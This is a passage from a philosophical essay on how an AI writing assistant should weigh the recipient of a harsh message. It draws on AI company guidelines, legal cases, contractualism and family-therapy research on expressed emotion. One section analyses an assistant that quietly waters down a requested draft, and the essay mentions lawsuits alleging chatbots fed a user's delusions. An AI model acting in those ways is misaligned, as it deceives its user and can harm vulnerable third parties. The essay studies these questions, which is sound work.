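Askell and Carlsmith also hold Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do than for things a user requested. By that standard, the line about carrying Daniel is worse than "lazy and selfish", because it was the assistant's idea. They treat harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. For example, they consider a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Any harm to Daniel would be of the second kind, because Maya chooses to send the message. But the draft is addressed to Daniel by name, so the assistant contributes more directly to the harm than a locksmith who teaches a general class.

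The constitution lists eight considerations for judging how much a possible harm should count. Some favour helping Maya, since she could write the message without help and it affects only one person, but others weigh against it, since Daniel hasn't consented and losing a home is hard to reverse. The list also includes vulnerability, but its example concerns vulnerable people who use Claude, not those who receive what it writes. For acts that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", the constitution says Claude should take care and make a judgment call.

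Claude's honesty rules forbid even white lies, but they give Daniel little protection because they apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts as itself, and a message from Maya is her assertion. If she asked for a text falsely claiming that the landlord wanted him out, only the rules on harm would give Claude a reason to refuse. Askell and Carlsmith say that helping someone manipulate another person into self-harm would be unacceptable, but they leave smaller deceptions to judgment.

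The constitution is clearer about what Claude owes Maya. Claude should tell her if it leaves something out, though it doesn't have to explain why. The constitution lists quietly delivering a watered-down version among the failings Claude should avoid. It would therefore permit a firm draft with the insult removed, provided Claude told Maya about the removal.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent. The guidance now comes under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),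 faithfulness is the foundation, and means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Minimizing harm means keeping to firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and following relevant social norms.

Daniel is one of "those affected" on an ordinary reading of the phrase, and a return to hospital after a contemptuous text might be a foreseeable consequence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already made it a goal to prevent serious harm "to users or others". But these values don't determine how much Daniel's circumstances should count against Maya's wishes.

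Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a line from the revised spec that is very close to Maya's case: "on reflection a user might regret sending an angry email". The model may raise this and help the user think, but it mustn't treat its guess about what they will later want as a decision they have already made. This would rule out quietly replacing Maya's ultimatum with an invitation to talk. But the passage is about the sender's regret and doesn't mention how the recipient might feel. If Maya were sure she'd never regret her message, the passage would give the model no reason to hesitate.

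Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also reports that the revision made "control and communicate side effects" a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. That guidance seems aimed mainly at systems that take actions on a computer, and it isn't obvious that a brother's distress counts as a side effect. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. His complaint seems fair for family messages. Both companies would presumably refuse to help Maya exploit Daniel's delusions, and both would help her ask for the rent. Neither has clearly settled what its model should do when she wants an insult she sincerely believes, or when the recipient is ill and the user isn't. Both also admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

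### Refusing, warning and leaving things out

Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* that when a user's request would wrong the recipient, the assistant should respond in proportion to the breach. They start from friendship. If a friend is abusive to a waiter, you might say something even though the abuse wasn't aimed at you, and they think an assistant should hold its user to similar norms. They suggest that the assistant could discourage the user with a comment or question, disengage by refusing the request, or distance itself by giving cooler or more basic help. It should usually begin with the mildest response that will do.

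The assistant can reasonably discourage the phrase "lazy and selfish" and refuse to write the threat about the hospital. Distancing is harder to defend, because if Maya got a flatter, less useful draft for being rude about Daniel, she might not realise that the assistant was holding back. Anthropic's rules forbid that kind of concealment. Lange and colleagues say that a brief explanation may help, but for a ghostwriter an explanation seems essential.

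They also don't list correct norms, because they think norms vary with culture and context, and they propose enforcing only a minimal set. Most people would probably accept the five duties in general terms, but they disagree about how to apply them, because "you're being lazy" is an ordinary remark in some families and could end a relationship in others.

### The duty to protect people from violence

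American law already makes some professionals responsible for people who aren't their clients. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at the University of California, told his therapist he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. As Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the clinicians notified the campus police, who found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Twenty-nine states now impose such a duty, another 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four recognise neither.

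Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts should consider a narrow duty to warn for AI companies. She starts from the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over disturbing conversations, but it didn't tell the police because it judged that the content didn't meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. Lior points out that a therapist who warns a victim has to break a strict duty of confidentiality, whereas AI companies owe their users much less, so a duty to warn would conflict with fewer of their other obligations.

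Lior also sees serious difficulties. Even trained clinicians predict violence poorly, and with so many users and so much violent talk online, false alarms would be common. Companies might start monitoring everyone's conversations, or stop monitoring to avoid knowing about threats, though she expects courts to reject the second tactic. People also often talk about violence without naming a target. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes a duty that arises only when software has flagged a conversation and a human has reviewed it.

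Some current lawsuits concern harm to people who weren't using the chatbot. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusion that she was plotting against him. Lior also discusses an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The accused gunman had allegedly talked at length with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon, and courts are beginning to consider whether OpenAI is partly to blame. The suit she discusses at most length, *Gavalas v. Google*, instead concerns the suicide of a user.

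All these cases involve killing or suicide, and none concerns a hurtful message that an assistant wrote for someone to send. Maya's request identifies exactly who is at risk, a condition that many AI cases fail to meet. But unless she says she means to attack Daniel, she poses no danger of violence, and *Tarasoff* doesn't apply. The case also differs because the therapist's fault was failing to act on what he knew, which the law is usually reluctant to punish. A company whose product writes the message is doing something to Daniel, so the absence of a duty to warn him doesn't show that the product may write anything Maya likes.

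American courts occasionally award damages for words alone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) describes a claim for intentionally or recklessly causing severe emotional distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Ordinary insults don't qualify, but conduct can become outrageous if the person responsible knows that the other person has a mental condition that makes them unusually susceptible to distress. A text calling Daniel lazy would almost certainly not qualify, but one written to revive a delusion that Maya knew about might.

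### True, lawful and cruel

The main objection to this view is that a message can breach none of the five duties and still do terrible damage. Suppose Maya had supplied all of the following, and that every word of it was true:

> Daniel, I have dreaded coming home every day since you left hospital. Mum and Dad asked me to tell you that you can't go back to them. I don't believe you will get better, and I don't want to be here to watch. Please be gone by Friday.

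The text contains no lie, threat or insult, and it reveals nothing to an outsider, but it may still be the worst thing anyone has ever said to Daniel. If it doesn't wrong him, *B* in Lepora and Goodin's formula is zero and so is the assistant's complicity, even if he is readmitted to the ward.

Supporters of the view can accept this. People sometimes have to tell someone a devastating truth, such as that a father won't see his grandchildren again, and an assistant that filtered messages by how much they would hurt might refuse the most important ones. This argument supports including the first, second and fourth sentences, which tell Daniel how Maya feels, where he can't go and when he has to leave. It does little to support including the prediction that he won't get better, because Maya gains almost nothing from telling him and it could do him more harm than the rest of the message.

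Supporters could instead add a duty not to be needlessly cruel. Most people probably think siblings owe each other at least that, and it would deal with the prediction. But to decide whether a sentence is *needless*, the assistant has to compare what it does for Maya with what it does to Daniel. If it does this throughout the message, it is weighing his interests, which this view was supposed to avoid. Supporters could limit the duty to grave and foreseeable damage, so that ordinary hurt feelings wouldn't count. This is the most promising repair, though how much it would protect Daniel depends on whether harsh words can set back someone recovering from psychosis.

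Another reply is that whether Maya wrongs her brother depends on why she wants to say it. The same sentence can be an honest explanation or an attempt to wound, and on many accounts only the second wrongs him. This distinction helps when a user says she wants her brother to suffer, but most users don't say so, and an angry person may not know whether she is trying to explain or to wound.

The assistant could also ask Maya whether she wants to tell Daniel that he won't recover. A loyal helper would ask this for her sake, even without any duty to Daniel. Asking would probably stop many messages that people would otherwise send in anger, but it wouldn't protect Daniel if Maya said yes.

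### The message to Daniel

For Maya's original request, supporters of this view would recommend the firm draft, with a short note saying that the assistant has left out "lazy and selfish". They would disagree about what to do if she asked for the words back. Some think an insult wrongs its target, so they would have the assistant decline, though Maya could type the words in herself. Others share Lazar's doubt that insults generally violate anyone's rights, and would have the assistant restore the words unless the accusation looked false, which the hospital stay gives a reason to suspect. Neither group would let the assistant add a reproach of its own.

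Because the message sets a deadline, the assistant should ask who is on the lease before it writes anything. If both siblings are, Maya usually can't make Daniel leave on her own authority, and telling him that he *must* go would mislead him about his rights. The firm draft's wording, "I need you to move out by Friday", is safer, but Daniel could easily take it as an order he has to obey.

Maya is not obliged to send the talk-first draft. If she does not intend to listen, its offer to hear how things are for Daniel would deceive him, and this view would forbid it.

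His illness limits what the assistant may write to him, but it doesn't entitle him to a gentler tone or an extra week. If he reads the firm message, packs a bag and is back in hospital within a month, a supporter of this view could feel sorry for him and still say that nobody had wronged him.

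## The view that the recipient's interests count in how the message is written

Sympathy for Daniel helps him more before Maya sends the message than afterwards. Some people therefore think the likely effect on a recipient is a reason to choose one wording over another, even when neither would breach a duty to him. On this view, if two sentences tell Daniel equally clearly that he owes rent, the assistant should write the one that will hurt him less.

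In the true but cruel message, Maya tells Daniel she doesn't believe he will get better. On this view, the likely hurt is reason enough for the assistant to suggest leaving that sentence out, without first deciding whether it wrongs him. But other reasons can outweigh this one, so the assistant might have to accept its inclusion if Maya had some real need to say it. Most people who hold this view would also keep the duties not to deceive, threaten or degrade Daniel.

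### How much the recipient counts

In the strong form of the view, everyone's interests count equally. The assistant gives Daniel's home and peace of mind the same weight as Maya's and writes whatever would be best overall. In the weak form, the user's aims come first. The assistant works out which drafts serve Maya about equally well, then uses Daniel's interests only to choose among them.

A little notation makes the difference clearer. Let *u<sub>M</sub>* be how well a draft serves Maya and *u<sub>D</sub>* how well it serves Daniel. Under the strong form, the assistant picks the draft with the highest *u<sub>M</sub>* + *u<sub>D</sub>*, adding a term for anyone else affected, such as their parents. Under the weak form, it sets a tolerance *t*, keeps every draft whose *u<sub>M</sub>* is within *t* of the best, and picks the one with the highest *u<sub>D</sub>* from those. Nobody can measure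 these quantities, but invented scores out of ten show how the two forms can disagree:

| Draft | Maya | Daniel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Firm | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Talk-first | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Equal weighting favours the talk-first draft by a point. Under the weak form with a tolerance of 1, only the polished and firm drafts remain, and Daniel's interests favour the firm one. With a tolerance of 3, all three drafts remain and the talk-first draft is chosen again. If the tolerance were large enough, the assistant would ignore Maya's interests and choose whichever draft suited Daniel best, which goes further than even the strong form. The choice of draft therefore depends heavily on how strictly people read "about equally well", and anyone who wants the user's interests to come first has to read it strictly.

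The firm draft's score of 8 also depends on Maya wanting her rent and her flat back, and on "lazy and selfish" being just how she happened to put it. If she wants Daniel to know what she thinks of him, the firm draft is much less useful to her.

The strong form is hard to accept when a user wants to leave someone. Suppose a woman asks for a text ending a two-year relationship, and her boyfriend will lose more from the breakup than she will gain. If the assistant weighs their interests equally, it seems that it should write something that keeps them together, though hardly anyone thinks she must stay because he would mind more. A defender can reply that people do better overall when they decide for themselves whom to live with, so an assistant that cared equally about everyone would leave such decisions to its users. This seems right, but it removes most of the practical difference between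 the strong form and the weak one.

### Responsibility to people who depend on your choices

Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) offers a reason for an assistant working for Maya to consider Daniel's interests too. Goodin argued that special responsibilities come from other people's vulnerability to our choices, and that far more people are vulnerable to us than we have made promises to. People usually think they owe more to family, friends and clients than to strangers, but they often explain this by saying that they took those duties on. The blog essay *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes Goodin as saying that we must protect others' interests "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to our choices or dependent on them.

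Daniel has no agreement with the assistant or the company behind it, but on Goodin's account the assistant still has a responsibility to him, because what he reads tonight depends partly on the words it chooses. The responsibility also varies with how easily the message could hurt the recipient. A father who will shrug off his son's angry text has a weaker claim to careful wording than a man who left a psychiatric ward six weeks ago.

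For Goodin, vulnerability means depending on a particular person for a particular thing. Daniel depends on Maya for somewhere to live, but on the assistant only for the wording of one message. So the assistant has a reason to word it carefully, but no authority to win him another week in the flat. Maya is vulnerable too, because if she can't find the words herself, she depends on the assistant to say what she means. Vulnerability alone doesn't settle whose claim should prevail when the two conflict.

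*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, from the same blog, criticizes Goodin's account. It agrees with him that some special duties don't come from voluntary commitments, but points out that others may. Many relationships involve both commitment and vulnerability. The company offered Maya a service and she accepted it, which gives her a claim that Daniel lacks. If the assistant owes something to Maya because of that commitment and something less to Daniel because of his vulnerability, this is close to the weak form.

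### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed another test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". To apply the test, you imagine everyone living under a principle and look for the most serious objection any one person could make. The objection must rest on a generic reason, such as being unable to trust people or run your own life, rather than on personal taste. A person can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens them more than some alternative would burden anybody else.

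One possible principle would let assistants write whatever serves the user, without considering the recipient. This would expose recipients to pain that benefits nobody. The user can say little in its defence, since by assumption a less hurtful draft would have served her about as well. Recipients can therefore reasonably reject the principle.

If a principle required assistants to weigh everyone's interests equally, the user would be the one with a serious complaint. Whenever the other person would mind more than she did, she couldn't count on help to refuse a request, leave a partner or ask a lodger to go. Most people would find that a heavy burden because it would reduce their control over their own lives.

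Under the weak form, the user puts up with an occasional suggestion, and the recipient avoids needless hurt. Daniel could still object that the firm draft leaves him without a home. But a principle that stopped assistants from writing it would hinder anyone who needed to end a living arrangement, including people with more serious reasons than unpaid rent. So the weak form probably does best on Scanlon's test, though someone who gave more weight to losing a home could disagree.

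But Scanlon's test is a test of wrongness, so if it supports the weak form of the view, ignoring Daniel's interests wrongs him, and the assistant has another duty, to word Maya's message carefully. This brings the view closer to the view that the assistant must only avoid wronging him. The duty of careful wording would in effect be a duty not to be needlessly cruel, which the assistant can apply only by comparing drafts.

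Suikkanen's *Contractualism* notes that critics have called Scanlon's theory redundant and have objected to its implications for people with limited cognitive abilities. The charge of redundancy has some force here, since people can presumably reject needlessly hurtful messages *because* they hurt needlessly, and one could give that reason without imagining any agreement. The worry about cognitive ability matters less for Daniel, because even if he were too unwell to argue about principles, others could still work out what someone in his position would have reason to object to.

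### Taking everyone's side

Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy (1920–2007) was a Hungarian American psychiatrist who founded contextual therapy, a kind of family therapy concerned with fairness between relatives. As a teenager, he saw people mock a man with schizophrenia and decided to become a psychiatrist, according to Ducommun-Nagy (2026) in *Mental illness*.

Boszormenyi-Nagy's central method was multidirected partiality, in which the therapist takes each person's side in turn instead of staying neutral. Each person explains in their own terms what they think is fair, with the therapist's full attention, in the hope that they will then be more willing to listen. He held that therapists are accountable to everyone their treatment may affect, including relatives who never attend a session. Daniel is in the same position as those relatives when Maya talks to her assistant.

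One of Ducommun-Nagy's cases shows how this can work when a relative is out of the room. Lea, aged 15, was in hospital with severe depression. Her mother had disconnected the family's phone and refused to say why, so Lea couldn't reach her friends. In a private session, the mother explained that people were calling to taunt her. Doctors had told her years earlier that these people were a delusion, and she didn't want her family to think she was crazy. The therapist acknowledged that her predicament was unfair, kept her secret, and asked about voicemail. The mother agreed to connect an answering machine because she believed the callers wouldn't dare leave a message. Lea could then hear from her friends again without her mother having to give up anything she cared about.

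This is the weak form at its best, because the therapist found an option that helped the absent daughter with almost no disadvantage to the mother. But it is one clinician's illustration, and Ducommun-Nagy says the approach needs more research. It also differs from Maya's case because families who see a contextual therapist have asked for help with their relationships, and Maya has only asked for a text.

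A person who has suffered an injustice has a fair claim to redress, but may pursue it in ways that hurt other people without noticing. Contextual therapists call this destructive entitlement, and it may be happening to Maya. In Ducommun-Nagy's experience, people's attitudes often change once someone recognises the original injustice. Before mentioning Daniel, an assistant could therefore acknowledge that Maya has been paying the rent and doing the housework for two people.

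Critics worry that considerate wording just reflects the manners of whoever trained the assistant. The talk-first draft is open to this complaint because "I'd like to hear how things are for you" sounds like a counsellor, and many families would find it odd, or more alarming than a blunt text. What relatives owe each other also varies. Doherty, an American family therapist, recalls a sign in a Singapore government building for something like a "Parent Court", where neglected parents could seek help enforcing their adult children's obligations.

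Boszormenyi-Nagy answered that fairness doesn't come from a fixed moral code. He wanted therapists to replace rigid ideas of good and bad with "the consideration of both sides of any relationship". On this account, a message is considerate if Daniel would find it so, whatever the company's staff think of it. A therapist could ask Daniel, but the assistant can only ask Maya how she and her brother normally talk and then write in that style. Her answer would also be one-sided, but she can probably judge how Daniel talks better than she can judge whether he is lazy.

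### Therapists who hear one side of a marriage

The closest human parallel to Maya's assistant may be a therapist who sees one partner alone. The client describes an unhappy marriage, the therapist sympathises, and the other partner isn't there to disagree. *Keeping or Ending Commitments* (Doherty, 2022) quotes a writer named Schwartz, who says that empathy leaves therapists "powerfully drawn to our patient's point of view in their assessment of others".

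Doherty's relative Monica learned from her husband, Rob, that he was having an affair. Soon afterwards, Rob spent two weeks in a psychiatric hospital with psychotic depression. His own therapist urged him not to make major decisions until he felt better. After two sessions, Monica's therapist suggested that she pursue the divorce Rob said he wanted, and attributed her reluctance to unfinished grief for her father. Monica fired the therapist, and the marriage recovered with the help of a different one. Doherty admits that the people who tell him such stories may have misunderstood or misremembered.

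He also describes something close to ghostwriting. In the 1980s and 1990s, some American therapists came to believe, without evidence, that huge numbers of their clients had been abused as children. Encouraged by these therapists to break with their families, clients sent their parents "goodbye" letters. Parents who had not abused their children could get much the same letter as parents who had.

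William Doherty and Steven Harris studied how often therapists undermine relationships. They asked people who had seen an individual therapist about relationship problems whether the therapist had said that their partner would never change, had a personality or mental disorder, or had bad motives. They also asked whether the therapist had said that the relationship was beyond repair or that breaking up was the best option. Clients commonly reported such statements, and those who reported more of them had worse relationship outcomes and left therapy earlier.

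Doherty, Harris and a colleague then surveyed 270 people who had been in couple therapy, recruited in 2018 and 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Forty per cent recalled their therapist making at least one of six undermining statements. The most common, recalled by 28 per cent, was a suggestion to try individual therapy instead of couple therapy. This seems much milder than telling people their marriage is over, and including it probably raises the 40 per cent figure a good deal. Fourteen per cent said the therapist had told one partner that the other had a personality problem. Ten or eleven per cent recalled each of the other four: that the couple were incompatible, that the therapist couldn't help, that the marriage was probably beyond repair, and that divorce was the best or most realistic option.

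Clients who recalled more kinds of statement found the therapy less helpful (a correlation of −0.25) and were more likely to have separated. The researchers reported that the odds of separating were 38 per cent higher for each additional kind of statement, but their regression coefficient (0.377, on a logarithmic scale) implies an increase of about 46 per cent.

These figures don't show that therapists broke up marriages. Some of the marriages may have been beyond repair, and people whose marriages ended may remember the gloomier remarks better. The researchers had no recordings to check. The couple therapists had met both partners, so hearing only one side can't be the whole explanation for their pessimism. The researchers suspect that many of these therapists lacked training in keeping two conflicting accounts in mind. If so, an assistant that heard from Daniel as well might still write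 unfairly about him.

Doherty raises the absent person's interests openly with the client. Joe, a divorced father, had threatened his seven-year-old son that he would never see him again if the boy called his stepfather "Dad". Doherty first acknowledged how frightened Joe was of losing his children, then told him that the threat had probably wounded the boy. Joe hadn't thought of it that way. They spent part of the session working out the words of an apology, so the therapist was helping to write a message partly for the sake of the boy, who wasn't his client.

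A therapist can also bring in the other person's point of view with a question. *Strategic use of observer-perspective questions in couples therapy* analyses a session in which a man called Melvin gives a long account of his partner Leyla's misconduct and his own innocence. The therapist asks him, "what do you think stopped Leyla from coming and talking to you directly", rather than sympathising, which might have confirmed him as the victim. Melvin leans in, his eyes widen, and he seems not to understand. An assistant could ask Maya what she thinks stops Daniel from doing the housework. She might find the question as baffling as Melvin did, or infuriating, but she could answer it in one sentence.

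### Loyal, but not too loyal

The AI company Google DeepMind published an early version of this view for assistants in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* in April 2024. In their chapter, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that alignment, or getting an AI system to act on the right values, involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They consider an assistant aligned with its user when it benefits the user on request and in the way the user expects. But they think this is only part of the problem, and that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" because users may want to do things that harm others.

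Gabriel and Keeling warn that developers may put users ahead of non-users, especially when the harm is spread thinly. The harm in Daniel's case is concentrated on him, but a company may see harsh family messages as small harms spread across many people, who never complain because they don't know its product was involved.

The chapter doesn't settle how much one recipient should count. "Society" is a much broader category than a user's brother. The chapter's discussion of limits draws on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, roughly that people may do as they like so long as they don't harm others. Taken literally, this would rule out many ordinary breakup texts, because they hurt the recipient. Gabriel and Manzini (2024), who summarize the whole report in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, also want developers to design assistants with non-users' needs in mind, but their main example of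 a conflict is thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at once.

The best objection to the report's slogan comes from its own discussion of assistants that help people pursue long-term goals, which says that users must have "full confidence" that the assistant is working solely for them, with no conflict of interest. A user who suspects that her assistant also considers her brother's interests may stop trusting its drafts, or switch to a product that never mentions him.

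Some users would leave, but others can trust a helper that considers other people if they know what it will do. Therapist friends told Doherty's client Laura to "ditch" her difficult mother. She went to Doherty because she thought he would also listen to the part of her that felt this was wrong. He helped her set limits on her mother's criticism and stay in touch. Family therapy clients also dislike therapists taking sides, at least when they are in the room. *Client Perspectives of Family Therapy* (Todd, Pond and Coomber, 2025), a review of qualitative studies, lists a therapist siding with one family member among the things that clients found unhelpful.

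Another complaint is that such suggestions are paternalistic towards Maya, but paternalism usually means interfering with someone for their own good, and these suggestions are made for Daniel's sake. They can still be preachy if the assistant brings up Daniel's feelings every time Maya revises a sentence, as though she couldn't be trusted to have heard the first time. The assistant should make the point once and then help her.

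### Drafts that the assistant quietly softens

An assistant that cares how Daniel will feel can easily avoid arguing with Maya by giving her a milder message than she asked for and not telling her. Anthropic tells Claude not to do this, but it is less obvious why it counts as deception, since Maya can read every word before she sends it.

Suppose she asks for the ultimatum and the assistant returns the talk-first draft without comment. The assistant thereby implies that this draft is its best attempt at the ultimatum. In fact, it could have written what she asked for but chose not to, and it kept this and its reason from her because she would probably have objected. Deliberately leaving someone with a false belief to avoid their objection is deception, even if every sentence in the draft is true.

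Reading the draft doesn't protect the user much, because she can't see the one it replaced. Even if she notices that the text is mild, she may assume that assistants just write that way and not realise she could have had something firmer.

A message that sounds negotiable can also make the quarrel worse. If Daniel is still in the flat on Friday evening because he thought the deadline was flexible, Maya will conclude that he ignored a clear deadline.

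But an assistant can pick a gentler word without deceiving anyone. Every draft involves dozens of choices that the user never specified, and nobody wants a note about each. If Maya had asked only for a message about the rent, the assistant could write "you still owe" instead of "you have failed to pay" without misleading her, because she had no expectation either way. It would deceive her if it changed something she asked for or would obviously care about. One check is whether it could explain the choice to her later without her feeling tricked. Companies could also say publicly that their assistants use the kinder of two equally clear phrases.

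The assistant can avoid creating the false belief by showing Maya a milder version, telling her what it has changed and letting her choose. It must also give her its real reason for the changes. Doherty distinguishes between telling clients that they may regret a decision and telling them that it will affect other people. If the assistant leaves out the insult for Daniel's sake but tells Maya only that the insult would weaken her position, it still deceives her about its motive.

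Even if the assistant is open about its choice, the order of the drafts probably affects what people send, since those in a hurry may well take the first one they see. Some draft has to come first, but the assistant can at least say which one is closest to the request.

### Maya's message under each form

Under the strong form, the assistant would need more information before writing. Losing his home six weeks after leaving hospital would probably harm Daniel more than another fortnight would harm Maya, so the assistant would most likely recommend the talk-first draft, perhaps with a later date, and tell her why. The answer could change if the arrears were about to cost Maya the flat, or if she were frightened of him, because her interests count as much as his. If she did not intend to listen, the assistant couldn't honestly write the invitation to talk and would have to argue for more time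 instead. If she rejected that too, a strict defender of equal weighting might say the assistant should refuse to write the ultimatum. A more practical defender would say it should write the firm draft, since Daniel would otherwise get whatever Maya typed herself.

Under the weak form, the deadline is Maya's decision. The assistant writes the firm draft and looks for anything that would help Daniel without costing her much, as Lea's therapist did with the voicemail. If he has nowhere to go, he is less likely to leave by Friday, so a line about finding somewhere could serve them both:

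> Daniel, you still owe your share of the rent and I can't go on covering it. I need you to move out by Friday. If you have nowhere to go, please ring the hospital team tomorrow and ask what help there is.

With the draft, the assistant would give Maya a short note:

> I left out "lazy and selfish" because it would probably hurt Daniel and wouldn't help you get the rent. I also added a line about the hospital team. I can change either of these.

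If Maya answers that she wants Daniel to hear the insult, the firm draft no longer serves her about as well as the harsher one, so the weak form of the view gives the assistant no further reason to leave the insult out. The assistant would put it back unless it had grounds to think that the words would wrong Daniel.

One suggestion is plenty if two unkind words will only spoil Daniel's evening, but it seems like very little if his sister's contempt can help put him back in hospital.

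## Whether criticism from relatives makes mental illness return

Since the late 1950s, researchers have found that people with schizophrenia relapse more often when they live with relatives who speak critically of them. If the criticism itself causes relapse, Maya's message could harm Daniel's health as well as hurt his feelings, and the three views differ sharply. People who think the assistant should serve only Maya would be relying on a false assumption that he can read and answer a harsh text without lasting harm. People who would stop the assistant only from wronging him could say that needless cruelty wrongs him when it endangers his health. People who already give his interests some weight would have to give them much more.

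But relatives may be more critical of patients who were already getting worse. In that case, calling a patient "lazy and selfish" would be insulting but wouldn't cause a relapse.

Most of this research concerns schizophrenia, a long-term illness in which psychosis tends to come and go. Maya mentions Daniel having only one psychotic episode, and he may never have another, so the figures are only a rough guide for him.

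### The patients who went home

In 1956 a group at the Medical Research Council's Social Psychiatry Unit in London, including the sociologist George Brown, began to study why psychiatric patients who left hospital so often came back, and whether they stayed well longer if they went home to a spouse or parents. Antić (2026) recounts in *Measuring emotions*, a history of the research, that patients who lived with their families relapsed more than those who lived independently, and that patients whose mothers went out to work did better than the rest.

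The group then tried to find out what about the families was linked to relapse. For a study published in 1962, they saw 128 men in hospital just before discharge, interviewed the relatives at home, and met both together soon afterwards. More than half of the men got worse within a year. Those who went back to highly emotionally involved relatives were more likely to relapse, even after the researchers allowed for how ill each man was at discharge.

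Raters in these early studies could find fault with ordinary behaviour. They described one mother's dominance as "not marked but unmistakable" because she watched her son closely and once brushed cigarette ash off his shirt.

Two later studies made the idea famous. Brown, Birley and Wing repeated the earlier work in *Influence of Family Life on the Course of Schizophrenic Disorders* (1972), and Vaughn and Leff repeated it again in *The Influence of Family and Social Factors* (1976), adding a comparison with depressed patients. The two studies had similar results. Over nine months, 51 per cent of the patients from homes high in expressed emotion relapsed, compared with 13 per cent of those from homes low in it, according to the combined figures in *The determinants of emotional climate in families of patients with schizophrenia*.

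Brown and colleagues thought this happened because some patients' thinking becomes disordered whenever life gets too complicated. On this account, such a patient protects himself from an intrusive household by withdrawing, but he may withdraw so far that he can no longer look after himself. The best surroundings would therefore be structured and emotionally neutral, and call for few complex decisions. Vaughn and Leff's results fit the idea that withdrawal protects patients, since two thirds of those who had avoided their families in the months before admission were well at follow-up.

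The theory doesn't obviously favour the gentlest of Maya's three drafts, which asks Daniel for an emotional conversation tonight about a decision nobody has made yet. It doesn't show that the firm draft is harmless either. Brown and Birley had found in earlier work that a significant change in a patient's social surroundings often came in the three weeks before symptoms flared up. Losing his home by Friday would surely be such a change, even if his sister told him politely.

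### What the interview measures

The standard measure of expressed emotion is the Camberwell Family Interview. An interviewer talks to the relative in private about the history of the illness, the patient's symptoms and behaviour, who does which household jobs, and how the relative and patient get on. The interview took several hours until Vaughn and Leff shortened it to about 90 minutes.

A rater then scores the recording, by tone of voice as well as content, for five things: critical comments, hostility, emotional overinvolvement, warmth and positive remarks. Hostility means rejecting the person as a whole, not just complaining about something they did. One father in Antić's material said of his son, "I wish he'd walk out the door and leave us in peace." Another parent called the patient "such a selfish person". Overinvolvement covers self-sacrifice, overprotection and exaggerated distress.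 One mother scored two on a five-point scale only because she became tearful while describing her son's difficulties.

Researchers usually class a relative as high in expressed emotion if they show any hostility, score at or above a cut-off for overinvolvement, or make six or more critical comments. Six critical comments is not an extreme number. In *Expressed Emotion and Attributions in Parents With Schizophrenia*, which used a modified version of the interview, four of the 20 parents in a comparison group with no serious mental illness made at least six.

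These ratings cover what a relative says about the patient to an interviewer in the patient's absence, not what the relative says to the patient. A father might complain at length to a sympathetic researcher because he keeps his complaints to himself at home. Another might be charming throughout a 90-minute interview and then spend the evening shouting at home.

Maya's conversation with the assistant therefore resembles the Camberwell interview more than her text to Daniel does. She listed her grievances about an absent brother to a patient listener, and "lazy" and "selfish" would probably count as critical comments, perhaps as hostility. If researchers had recorded her, they would have rated her prompt to the assistant without seeing the text to Daniel.

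What relatives say in private seems to be somewhat related to what patients experience. Ferentinos, Douki and colleagues (2024), in *Differential correlates of criticism versus emotional overinvolvement towards patients with schizophrenia*, used a shorter measure, in which a carer talks about the patient for five uninterrupted minutes. They recorded 22 nurses speaking about 40 residents of Greek halfway houses, and 56 parents speaking about 40 patients who lived at home. They also asked the patients to rate, on a ten-point scale, how critical the nurses or parents had been of them in the past month. Residents who felt more criticised tended to have nurses who criticised them more in the recordings. The criticism may therefore reach patients, though carers could convey it by rolling their eyes or slamming a door as well as by speaking.

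### How strong the link is

A 1998 meta-analysis combined the results of 27 studies of schizophrenia. It found an average correlation of about 0.31 between high expressed emotion and relapse, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. If half of all patients relapsed and half lived in homes with high expressed emotion, a correlation of that size would mean that about two thirds of patients in those homes relapsed, compared with about one third of other patients.

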